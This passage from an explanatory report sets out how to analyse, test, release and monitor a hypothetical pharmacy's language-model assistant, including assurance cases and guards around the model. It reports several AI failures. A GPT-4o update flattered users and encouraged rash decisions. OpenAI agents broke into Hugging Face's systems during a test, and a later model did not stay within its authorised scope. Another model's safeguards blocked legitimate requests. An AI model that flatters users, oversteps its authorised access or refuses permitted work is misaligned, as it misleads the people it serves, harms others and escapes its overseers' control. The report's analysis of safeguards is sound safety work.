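The hypothetical pharmacy should care more about how often its supplier replaces the model and how long the old one remains available. OpenAI's *Research* page lists GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a technical blog's summary of the companies' announcements. A customer that always moved to the latest Sol would have used three models in eight weeks. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released a total of eight new models between 9 and 18 November.

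But companies don't have to switch to a new model at once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and promised not to retire it for at least a year. If the pharmacy spent the first five months analysing that model, it could still use it for at least seven. Waiting would put the pharmacy a few months behind its rivals, but switching first would leave its customers talking to an unanalysed model for those five months.

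### New models, altered products and unplanned uses

A new model can break a control that worked on the old one. Suppose the invented pharmacy's software forces the model to use the leaflet lookup tool before it answers a dosing question. TecAdmin reports that Claude Fable 5.2 rejects any request that forces it to use a particular tool. If the pharmacy switched to that model, every dosing question would produce an error. The pharmacy would notice immediately and could have ordinary software fetch the leaflet instead.

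Other changes would be harder to notice. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2's safeguards block about 55% fewer legitimate requests than its predecessor's did. That probably helps most customers, but if the pharmacy had been relying on the old model's excessive caution to stop risky conversations about medicines, it would get no warning that this protection had weakened.

The product can also change while the model stays the same. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) lists more than 20 major announcements from a single event in September, including agents that take on continuing responsibilities. The pharmacy might use such an agent to remind customers to reorder their tablets. The model's test scores would not change, but the reminders would create a new hazard, because they could keep arriving after a doctor had told the customer to stop taking the medicine.

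Staff may also use generative AI in ways that nobody planned centrally. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe "massive, decentralized demand", since generative AI is cheap, easy to use and applicable to almost any job. In the invented pharmacy, the marketing team might use a public chatbot to write emails about hay fever tablets, and the warehouse might connect the assistant to delivery records, without the analyst hearing about either.

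The interviewed executives also struggled to keep up with the products they had bought. One said a supplier's staff are not allowed to show customers a slide deck more than 48 hours old, because the information goes out of date. Another now meets suppliers every quarter to discuss their plans, a more active approach than the company had ever taken before.

Van der Meulen and colleagues warn of "autonomy creep", in which an organisation gradually gives agents more authority without reconsidering who oversees them. The pharmacy might start by letting its assistant draft refunds for a clerk to approve. It might then let the assistant pay refunds under £10 by itself, then those under £50, and finally move the clerk to other work. Each step looks small, and nobody decides whether the assistant should pay £50 refunds unsupervised.

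Permissions can combine in the same way. An agent with access to delivery addresses and another with access to medical conversations may each be acceptable, but together they could reveal where someone with a particular illness lives. Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend an inventory of every generative AI tool in use, recording its model, instructions, data, permitted uses, human reviewers and the person accountable for it. For agents, the inventory should also list permissions. The pharmacy needs this inventory before it can decide what to reanalyse.

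### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is one of the best-documented examples of a change that passed its tests. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 under the same model name. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and could encourage their anger or rash decisions.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward signal, a score that steers a model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

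Before release, OpenAI ran its standard automatic tests, safety tests for serious harms, and a trial in which a small share of users received the new version. The automatic results looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Experts also talked to the model, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

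By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the numbers look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, offer an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before a launch, and announce small updates as well as large ones.

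Running the same tests for more days probably wouldn't have helped much, because none of them measured the hazard. The user trial was misleading, because people often enjoy flattery and so a sycophantic model could score well. The hypothetical pharmacy could easily make the same mistake, since its customers may prefer an assistant that gives a dose immediately to one that first asks about age, strength and other medicines. A satisfaction score would then favour the more dangerous version.

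### Shorter testing periods

Some testers have complained that they don't have enough time. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of the original GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to assess new models, down from several months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that it was confident in its testing for catastrophic risks.

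The reports rely largely on anonymous sources, and a shorter testing period doesn't prove that the testing was worse. A company with enough computers can run tests in an afternoon that used to take weeks, but this speed helps mainly with questions the testers already know how to ask. The tester who needed two months was describing discoveries, and people need time to notice something odd and follow it up.

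### What a change invalidates

The invented pharmacy can save time by redoing only the parts of the analysis that a change affects. Mylius argues that STPA makes this easier because it records the links from each scenario to an unsafe command, a hazard and a loss. When a tool changes, the analyst can find its commands in the control structure and follow those links to the affected parts. Mylius demonstrated STPA on one published scenario and did not measure how much time an update would save, but the argument is plausible, and a spreadsheet with the same links would also work.

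For the pharmacy assistant, the following events should trigger a review:

| Trigger | Parts to redo | Parts that probably still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces or updates the model | All measured failure rates, likelihood ratings, attack tests and the judge's calibration | Losses, severity ratings and most of the control structure |
| Someone edits the instructions | Tests of the edited rule and of every other rule in the prompt | Tests of the refund tool |
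| The assistant gains a tool, permission or kind of memory | Control structure, unsafe commands, threat model and combinations with existing tools | Severity ratings for existing harms |
| The leaflets or ingredient list change | Quotation tests and checks for duplicate ingredients | Refund analysis |
| Customers, languages or volume change | The mix of test questions and the expected number of failures | Failure rates for kinds of conversation that haven't changed |
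| Another department adopts the assistant | Purpose, boundary, users and losses | Ordinary software checks, if nobody has altered them |
| A failure reaches a customer, or nearly does | The assumption that should have prevented it, and every entry that uses it | Entries that don't use it |

A model change invalidates most of the measurements but leaves much of the reasoning intact. A new tool can do the opposite, since the dosing failure rate may hardly change while the control structure in the analysis is missing a whole branch. Editing one sentence of the prompt requires testing more than the behavior that sentence addresses, because adding requirements can reduce compliance with others, as an earlier section described.

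Working only from a list of changes can make a missed change permanent, as Google's road closures program illustrates. The program was designed to compare each new file of closures with the previous file and add any differences to the map. If it failed to add a closure, the next comparison would show no difference, so the closure would never appear and the map could send drivers into a parade. The designers had assumed that the previous file matched the map.

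An analyst who reviews only what has changed since the last review assumes that the last review missed nothing. If it missed a new tool, every later review will treat that tool as old. The pharmacy should therefore occasionally compare the whole analysis with the running system, perhaps every three months. That would also reveal autonomy creep, because the analyst would compare today's £50 refunds with the authority that someone last formally approved.

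The triggers also have to reach somebody. In 2021 a Google program that adjusts how much computing capacity each service may use received wrong information and scheduled a drastic cut for an important service. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that people could intervene, but it sent no alert. The cut went ahead and caused a significant outage. A notice period is equally useless if the pharmacy's supplier emails the announcement to an employee who left last year. A named person should receive these notices, and where the pharmacy controls the change, it should not take effect until that person agrees.

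### Regression tests when answers vary

Regression tests check whether a change has broken something that used to work. Programmers commonly run them automatically and block a release if any test fails. That rule doesn't suit a language model. Suppose the pharmacy has 1,000 test conversations and the current assistant fails each one on 0.1% of runs. Even if nothing has changed, at least one test will fail in 63% of runs of the full set.

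Repeating a failed test until it passes would be worse, because it hides real failures. The testers could instead run the failed conversation 100 times on both the old and new versions. They will probably see no further failures if the failure rate is still 0.1%, but about 20 on the new version if its rate has risen to 20%. Where ordinary software enforces a rule, such as the block on a second refund, a single failure should still stop the release.

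The test set needs at least one conversation for every unsafe command in the analysis, plus every failure that has reached a customer. It also needs recent questions, because customers' questions change. Some of the tests should stay hidden from whoever edits the instructions. Otherwise that person may keep adjusting the wording until the visible tests pass, and the results will be a poor guide to how the product handles other conversations.

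After a model change, labelling a fresh sample for the automatic judge could take the pharmacists longer than running the tests. Labelling 2,000 conversations at a minute each takes about 33 hours, so the managers should schedule that time before they promise a launch date.

### Staged release and a rule for stopping

Tests can't include everything customers will ask, so the pharmacy should release a new version gradually. It could begin by sending copies of real questions to the new version without showing anyone its answers, and with the refund tool disconnected. It could then give the new version to 1% of customers in the first week, 10% in the second and 50% in the third.

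Suppose that the new version gives a dangerous dose in one conversation in 10,000, and that the pharmacy hears about only one case in ten:

| Share of customers | Conversations in a week | Expected dangerous answers | Chance that the pharmacy hears of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,700 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 10% | 47,000 | 5 | 37% |
| 50% | 233,000 | 23 | 90% |
| 100% | 467,000 | 47 | 99% |

Staged release works well against common failures, which show up while few customers are exposed, but it is weak against rare ones. A week without complaints at the 1% stage gives the pharmacy almost no information about a failure this rare. Reading more conversations would help more than waiting for complaints. If pharmacists caught every dangerous answer at the 10% stage, the chance of discovering the problem at that stage would rise from 37% to 99%.

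The pharmacy should decide in advance what will make it stop. Google uses an error budget, which is an agreed amount of loss over a given period. A team can release changes as fast as it likes until it uses up the budget, then it must stop and reset. The USENIX article adds that some losses, such as privacy breaches and lost data, now have a budget of zero.

For the invented pharmacy, the rule might be:

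- If wrong refunds exceed £2,000 in a month, only fixes may go out until the next month.
- If the assistant gives one customer a dangerous dose, all dosing questions go to pharmacists and the previous version returns while the analyst investigates.
- If logging or the weekly review stops working, the release goes no further.
- The pharmacist on duty can stop a release without a manager's permission, and doesn't need a statistic to justify it.

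A zero budget for dangerous doses determines what happens after the first case. It doesn't mean the pharmacy has shown the rate to be zero. The last item lets the pharmacist stop the new version, a power that GPT-4o's uneasy testers lacked. Some stops will be false alarms, but spending a few more days on the old version usually does little harm.

Restoring the old version takes time and is possible only if that version is still available. If it took 24 hours, as it did for GPT-4o, the pharmacy's assistant would hold another 67,000 conversations in the meantime unless somebody switched it off. Restoring the old version also doesn't correct a dose that a customer has already written down, so the pharmacy also needs to be able to find and contact the people affected.

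### Doing the analysis faster

Automation is an obvious answer to the shortage of time and analysts. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes a three-day STPA workshop that filled up within days of being announced. Only about half of those registered came, and most attendees didn't go on to try the method on their own systems. Google has since been preparing short recorded lessons with homework.

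Mylius expects structured methods to help because they divide the work into small tasks that a language model can attempt and a person can check. However, Mylius cites Graydon and Lehman, who concluded in 2025 that people should treat using language models to write safety arguments as experimental until more research supports it. Mylius thinks newer reasoning models could soon be much more reliable.

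Checking may become the bottleneck. If a model produces 1,000 scenarios in ten minutes and a pharmacist needs two minutes to assess each, checking them all takes 33 hours. A tired pharmacist may approve most of them after a glance, leaving the pharmacy with a long document that nobody has thought through.

Some of the value of a hazard analysis comes from making people talk to each other. On Google's podcast, Jeffrey Snover recalls asking teams what their system was supposed to do and getting silence. A language model would probably have offered a plausible purpose immediately, and a team might never have discovered that its members didn't agree on one.

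Teams can also save time by doing only part of the analysis. Theo Klein says on the same podcast that Google usually completes only about 20% of an STPA, often because the team has found so many problems by then. Stopping there is reasonable if the problems are urgent, but finding many problems is a poor reason to think that few remain. If the road closures program's seven flaws came from 20% of an STPA, and the rest revealed flaws at the same rate, there would be about 35 in total. The real number may be lower, since a sensible team would start with the riskiest parts.

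Snover acknowledges this compromise. He contrasts commercial software with nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, whose designers have to deal with every problem the analysis finds. The pharmacy has both kinds of risk. A partial analysis would be enough for refunds, where the pharmacy can afford the cost of mistakes. For doses, the analyst should work through every command that could lead to an overdose, and automate repetitive work such as running tests, finding entries that a change affects and applying the STPA checklist.

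### Whether anyone chooses the pace

All these methods are ways to cope with the speed of change. Companies could also slow down, since the design of a language model doesn't require them to release one every few weeks, and in 2026 two leading companies showed that they could stop releasing at that pace.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. It kept its largest planned run of that type on hold until 28 August. In late September it announced a wider pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our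 alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

The usual reply is that competition leaves companies little choice. A company that stops alone may lose customers, staff and investment, while its rivals release similar models anyway. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, which would make little sense if each company could slow down without putting itself at a disadvantage.

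Events since then support both sides. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, the day after the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, so withholding one model didn't stop the company from selling another. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after that report. *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), a Romanian news report, mentions additional filters for some cybersecurity requests. Such filters restrict what users can ask for, which addresses a different problem from a model exceeding its authority.

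The pauses show that companies can delay training and releases when they consider the danger serious enough. No company has tried to slow down for years while its rivals carried on, so we don't know whether one could. Competition makes waiting expensive, and managers can weigh that cost against the risk. Google's error budget came from the same calculation. Snover recalls his colleague Ben Treynor explaining that he could make any service reliable by getting it working and then forbidding changes, but that there would be no innovation.

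The hypothetical pharmacy has more freedom than its supplier and can roughly estimate what waiting would cost. Claude Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per token than the previous version. If the pharmacy spends £20,000 a month on the older model and its usage stays the same, delaying the switch for a five-month analysis would cost it £4,000 a month in lost savings, or £20,000 in total.

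## Arguing that the system is safe enough and checking after release

Even if the hypothetical pharmacy delays switching models, somebody eventually has to sign a statement that the assistant is safe enough to use. In older safety-critical industries, an assurance case, also called a safety case, often supports that statement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

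### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings, such as "the pharmacy never pays two refunds for one order". Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment that supports a claim, and the argument explains why the evidence is enough. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a hierarchy in which each step establishes a claim from smaller claims or from evidence, ending in one top claim about the whole system.

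The claim about refunds depends on two smaller claims: that the refund tool rejects a second request for the same order, and that nothing else can pay a refund. Programmers can support the first with the code and its tests. The second requires a list of everyone and everything that can make payments. If the list leaves out the telephone team, the pharmacy may still pay twice even if the tool works perfectly.

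Speed, non-determinism and ambiguity each weaken a case like this. Evidence no longer applies when the product changes, so every test report in the pharmacy's file should name the version it describes. Adelard points out that engineers can usually show that a repair to conventional software doesn't affect the rest of the program, but they can't show the same after retraining a model.

Because the assistant's answers vary, its test results are ranges rather than exact values, and the uncertainty grows as the argument combines them. Suppose the top claim depends on ten smaller claims and the analyst is 95% sure of each. If the smaller claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

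The top claim is also in ordinary language. "The assistant is acceptably safe for answering questions about medicines" could mean that it is safer than the pharmacy's old search box, or that it is as safe as a pharmacist. Suppose dangerous dosing errors occurred in one in 2,000 searches, and occur in one in 10,000 conversations with the assistant and one in 20,000 with a pharmacist (all invented figures). The assistant is then acceptable on the first reading but not the second. The managers need to choose the comparison before they see the results.

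### Putting little trust in the model

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways to argue that a system containing AI is safe. One is to show that the AI itself is trustworthy. The other, which they favour, is to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that engineers can check by conventional methods. They reason that engineers must understand every critical component almost completely to assure a system, and that this is infeasible for machine learning.

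Their example is an AI-controlled drone. If the drone is safe anywhere inside a certain block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can check its position and a conventional guidance system can take over at the edge, so nobody has to predict what the AI will do.

Understanding a component also makes a clean test worth more. As an earlier section explained, if a system has run n times without failing and we know nothing else about it, the chance of another n clean runs is about 50%. For another 10n, it is about 9%. Now suppose that engineers have checked the code for a refund limit so carefully that they are 95% sure it contains no fault. Let x be the chance that a faulty version would have survived the n tests anyway. Then

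chance of 10n further clean runs = (0.95 + 0.05 x^11) / (0.95 + 0.05 x)

Even at the least favourable value of x, about 0.78, the result is 96%. Bloomfield and Rushby use this kind of reasoning, called conservative Bayesian inference, to explain what can justify confidence in aircraft software when testing alone could never be enough. They warn that this reasoning may not apply to AI components. The pharmacy can't start from 95% confidence that the model's free text is faultless, because the text is already known to contain faults.

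Simple guards tend to intervene crudely. A self-driving car that brakes hard for every unidentified object, for example, would be unpleasant and perhaps dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow a solution from nuclear power, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it if it deviates from normal operation, and a shutdown system stops it as a last resort. The limitation system makes shutdowns rare, but only the shutdown system has to be good enough to guarantee safety.

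The pharmacy could copy this. Suppose ordinary software holds back any reply in which the model has written a number next to a medicine's name, and a pharmacist handles the conversation instead. If that happens 40,000 times a month and each conversation takes five minutes, pharmacists spend more than 3,300 hours a month on them. A second model could check each reply first and have the assistant rewrite it without the number. If this works nine times out of ten, the pharmacists' work falls to about 330 hours. When the second model makes a mistake, the software still holds back the reply, so the pharmacists have more to do but customers are no worse off.

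Another option is to change the job so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track, where it wouldn't need to recognise pedestrians and other traffic.

Their low opinion of language models dates from 2024, and they expected major and perhaps surprising improvements. Better models weaken their remarks about frequent failures. Their central argument is less likely to become outdated, because engineers still can't derive even a lower failure rate from the design and have to rely on what testers observe.

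### Guarantees for some events, estimates for the rest

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic estimates for the wider range of risks. "Deterministic" here means that a limit holds in every case, not that the system always gives the same output. They recommend the same combination for advanced AI, but concede that its opacity makes strong guarantees difficult, and they want more research on AI that engineers can prove is safe.

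The pharmacy doesn't have to wait for that research, because a guarantee can apply to the ordinary software around the model. Adelard describes three claims that an operator might make about a possible AI failure:

- The rest of the system can tolerate it, whatever the AI does.
- It could be dangerous, but another component or a person will prevent the harm.
- It could be dangerous, but using the AI prevents or reduces more serious risks.

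A limit on refunds supports the first claim. Adelard adds that the limit alone can't justify using AI, since a random number generator behind the same limit would be equally harmless. The operator also has to show that the AI does the job better than the alternatives.

A system guaranteed to meet its requirements can still be unsafe if those requirements overlook a hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, state that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents that did involve failures of software assurance to the requirements themselves. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers hadn't dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. The pharmacy's programmers could likewise prove that no cash refund exceeds £20 but forget that the assistant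 can also issue vouchers.

Touzet and colleagues also warn against treating a safety case as a substitute for a risk model. A safety case is an argument for a conclusion, whereas a risk model is supposed to identify the possible routes to harm and estimate how likely and severe each one is. They want the safety case to use the risk model's results. For the pharmacy, that means finishing the hazard analysis before anyone drafts the top claim. Someone who starts with "the assistant is safe" will easily collect evidence for that claim but struggle to notice problems like the lemon drink.

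### Where common safeguards fail

The simplest safeguard is to limit what people may use the product for. The pharmacy could restrict the assistant to adults asking about medicines sold without a prescription. Engineers call the conditions for which they designed a system its operational design domain, and they try to detect when the system leaves it. This is harder for a conversation than for a drone's position, which is easy to check. For example, a parent may ask about "my dose" when the tablets are for a child. Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a guard that can't distinguish people who want a text rewritten to improve their English from people who want to plagiarise it.

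Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions it needs. If the assistant looks up orders with the customer's own login, it can't access other customers' orders, so no prompt can make it reveal them. This fails when a permitted action is itself harmful, such as telling somebody to take another tablet, which the assistant can do without any special permission.

Fixed checks on outputs are easy to run and test. A program can reject a reply that contains "4 g" or "two tablets" outside an approved quotation, but it will let through "another one is fine" and "the same again". A longer list of forbidden phrases would catch these two but still miss others, and it would also block harmless replies about deliveries, such as "another one is on its way".

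A check that catches dangerous advice in any wording has to interpret language, which in practice means using another model. Bloomfield and Rushby classify a guard that depends on AI as unassured, because it may misinterpret the situation it is supposed to check. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never predicted her path correctly. Even a perfectly reliable rule against driving into pedestrians wouldn't have helped, because the software hadn't identified her as one. A checking model that fails to identify paracetamol as an ingredient of the lemon drink has the same weakness. It is still worth using to reduce failures, provided that the pharmacy measures how many it catches and doesn't describe it as a guarantee.

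Human approval may not solve this, even though people understand language, because people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely, as Bloomfield and Rushby note. High volume makes careful approval even harder. They mention military systems that propose 100 targets a day, where human analysts used to find about 50 a year, and doubt that anyone can meaningfully review so many. Adelard adds that organisations sometimes put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", who takes the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of noticing.

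The pharmacy can test its human safeguard like any other. If a clerk approves 600 refunds a day, the managers could slip in five that are clearly wrong and count how many the clerk rejects. They should also check how long each approval takes, because a clerk who spends three seconds on each one isn't reading the conversation.

### The pharmacy's assurance case

In short form, the invented pharmacy's case might rest on three claims:

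| Claim | Safeguard | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refunds through the assistant can't cost more than £10,000 a day | Ordinary code allows £20 per order, once, and stops all refunds at the daily limit | Code review; tests at £20 and £20.01; a list of every way to pay a refund or issue a voucher | Customers can still talk their way into small refunds; a fraudster can use up the limit and leave none for honest customers |
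| 2. Every dose shown in the "dose box" is the approved text for the product, strength and age selected | The customer chooses from menus and ordinary software copies the database entry; the model can't write in the box | Comparison of every entry with its leaflet; tests of the lookup | The customer selects the wrong product, or is taking another with the same ingredient |
| 3. The assistant's other text rarely contains dangerous advice about medicines | Instructions to the model; a second model checks each reply | Measured failure rates | See below |

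Claim 3 needs statistical evidence, whereas claims 1 and 2 rest mostly on code that programmers can inspect. Suppose pharmacists read 30,000 representative test conversations, with the second model switched off, and found no dangerous advice. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below one in 10,000, which would mean at most 200 failures a month. In a separate test, the second model caught 180 of 200 dangerous replies, so its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 85%. Up to 30 dangerous replies a month, or 360 a year, might then reach customers.

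At the low end of the earlier estimate of deaths, one customer in ten follows such advice and one in 1,000 of those dies. That gives 0.036 deaths a year, or one in 28 years, which is 360 times the former ExxonMobil engineer's rough limit of one in 10,000 a year. The true figure may be far lower, but the pharmacy has no evidence that it is. To show by testing alone that the system meets this limit, the pharmacists would have to read about 10.8 million conversations without finding a failure.

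So the case fails at claim 3, and the pharmacy has found this out before launch. It could follow the example of the shuttle bus and change the assistant's job. When a customer asks about medicines, the assistant could reply only with the dose box and sentences that pharmacists have written in advance. The model would only choose which sentences to show. It might choose an unhelpful one, so the pharmacists would have to write sentences that are safe even when they don't fit the question, such as "Please speak to a pharmacist before taking any more."

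Customers would still use free text for orders and deliveries, and some would ask about doses there anyway. Suppose this happens in 16,000 conversations a month. About 6,000 of the 30,000 test conversations concerned doses, so the upper bound on the rate of dangerous advice in such conversations is one in 2,000. If the model does no worse in the order chat, up to eight of the 16,000 would contain dangerous advice, and about one of those would get past the second model. The upper estimate would fall by a factor of 25, to about 14 times the engineer's limit.

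The managers could reduce the risk further by blocking medicine names in the order chat, or they could try Adelard's third kind of claim and argue that the assistant prevents more overdoses than it causes. Customers who can't get an answer at midnight may guess, and some will guess wrong. The argument is legitimate if the pharmacy has good evidence for it, including measurements of what customers do without the assistant, and not just a manager's belief that it is "better than nothing".

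### What monitoring can find

After launch, the pharmacy can check the case against real conversations. Suppose that the assistant's actual failure rate is one in 10,000, so that about 200 of the month's 2 million conversations contain a failure. Pharmacists review 20,000 conversations chosen at random. The chance that they see no failure at all is

(1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 0.14

So reviewers would find no failures in about one month in seven. If they notice only half of the failures they review, that chance rises to 37%.

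Detecting a change is even harder. At the original rate, the reviewers would find two failures a month on average. If they raise an alarm whenever they find six or more in a month, they will raise a false one about once every 60 months. But if the failure rate doubles, they will have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the change in any given month. Detection may take several months, and the supplier may have replaced the model again by then.

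Reviewers can find more failures by focusing on the conversations where failures are most likely. If all 200 failures occur in the 400,000 conversations about doses, and software can identify those conversations, a review of 20,000 of them will find ten failures on average and will almost always find at least one. But this review can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody expected, such as a risky suggestion in a chat about a late parcel, so the pharmacy should keep part of its reviewing time for a purely random sample of all conversations.

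Some AI systems also give a confidence value with each output. Adelard advises against treating this value as the probability that the output is correct, because there is little evidence that the two are connected. The pharmacy could test whether outputs with low values fail more often, but it shouldn't exclude conversations with high values from review.

Transcripts don't show what customers did afterwards, and customers don't complain about failures they don't notice. The pharmacy could call a random sample of customers the next day and ask what they took and when. A few hundred calls would reveal little about rare failures, but they might show that people regularly misunderstand the dose box even when it is correct.

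All of this depends on the logs. Bloomfield and Rushby say logging is one of the functions that may need as much care as safety functions, and cite the British Post Office's Horizon system, whose failures were very hard to prove. If the pharmacy's logging software drops conversations when the servers are busy, the missing ones may be those where something went wrong.

### What regulators and developers ask for

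The formal demands fall mainly on the companies that build the most capable models. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The framework covers models that the company has released and, in some cases, those it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. Touzet and colleagues note that the European code explicitly calls on its signatories to model systemic risks.

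According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary account, OpenAI commits under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. The requirement to revise after such changes matters more, since a supplier can release several models in six months.

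OpenAI has also asked for stricter law, supporting mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities, and state legislation until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

Critics have found developers' voluntary frameworks much weaker than an assurance case. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five of them, the latest from March 2025, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating it. They also inserted missing words into the companies' sentences, changing a safeguard for models that "pose" a risk into one for models that "we assess to" pose it. The difference is important because a test can miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports, so the criticism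 of its 2025 version may no longer apply.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that codes of practice are the right tool, particularly for products with a specific function. They argue that other industries moved from codes to assurance cases after learning that safety depends on the hazards of a particular system in its setting. For example, the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of them. By the same logic, a supplier's report can be evidence in the pharmacy's assurance case but can't replace it, because the supplier doesn't know about the pharmacy's leaflets, refund tool or customers.

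The advice available to companies in the pharmacy's position is less formal. *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (Alexander, 2026) gives a personal view from the University of York. Alexander would let people generate stock pictures with hardly any process. For decisions about credit or summaries of medical tests, he wants organisations to foresee likely failures, build a wider system around the tool to compensate for them, and monitor its use. He warns that this may be more like developing custom software than buying a program, and that a use that seemed to work in a prototype may not be viable.

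Adelard's report for the UK nuclear regulator is a contractor's study, not a set of rules. According to the report, the regulator expects two independent lines of support for computer-based safety systems: the builder should show excellent practice at every stage of production, and somebody independent should examine the finished system. AI weakens both, because there is little settled good practice to follow and the independent examiner can do little with a trained model except test it from outside. Adelard recommends developing assurance methods on systems that only inform, advise or take limited actions before attempting fully autonomous ones.

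### What an auditor can repeat

*Mind the Gap*, an undated introduction to auditing language-model products, describes AI audit frameworks and auditor accreditation criteria as still evolving, and assurance for systems based on language models as in its "infancy".

An auditor at the invented pharmacy could repeat some of the work exactly. She could request a refund of £20.01 to confirm that the code rejects it, compare database entries with the leaflets, and recalculate every interval from the recorded results. She could also show other pharmacists a sample of old transcripts to see whether they agree with the original labels.

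When the auditor reruns the conversations, however, she should expect a similar failure rate but not the same failures. Suppose the pharmacy reported 12 failures in 10,000 test conversations and she finds 20 in another 10,000. If the true rate were the same both times, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five, so it wouldn't justify an accusation. If she found 30, chance would be a poor explanation. She and the pharmacy should agree in advance on how large a difference would count as a failure to reproduce the result.

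She may not be able to get other evidence. If the supplier has withdrawn the model that the pharmacy tested, nobody can rerun those tests, and only the logs remain. She can't inspect the supplier's training process unless the supplier lets her. Privacy rules may also stop her from reading customers' full conversations.

She also can't judge the hazard analysis from the finished document alone. Alexander argues that hazard lists and safety cases are valuable mainly for what people learn about the system while making them, and that nobody can tell from the result how well they learned it. But she could pick one entry, such as the lemon drink, and ask the staff how they found it, what they changed because of it, and which similar products they checked afterwards.
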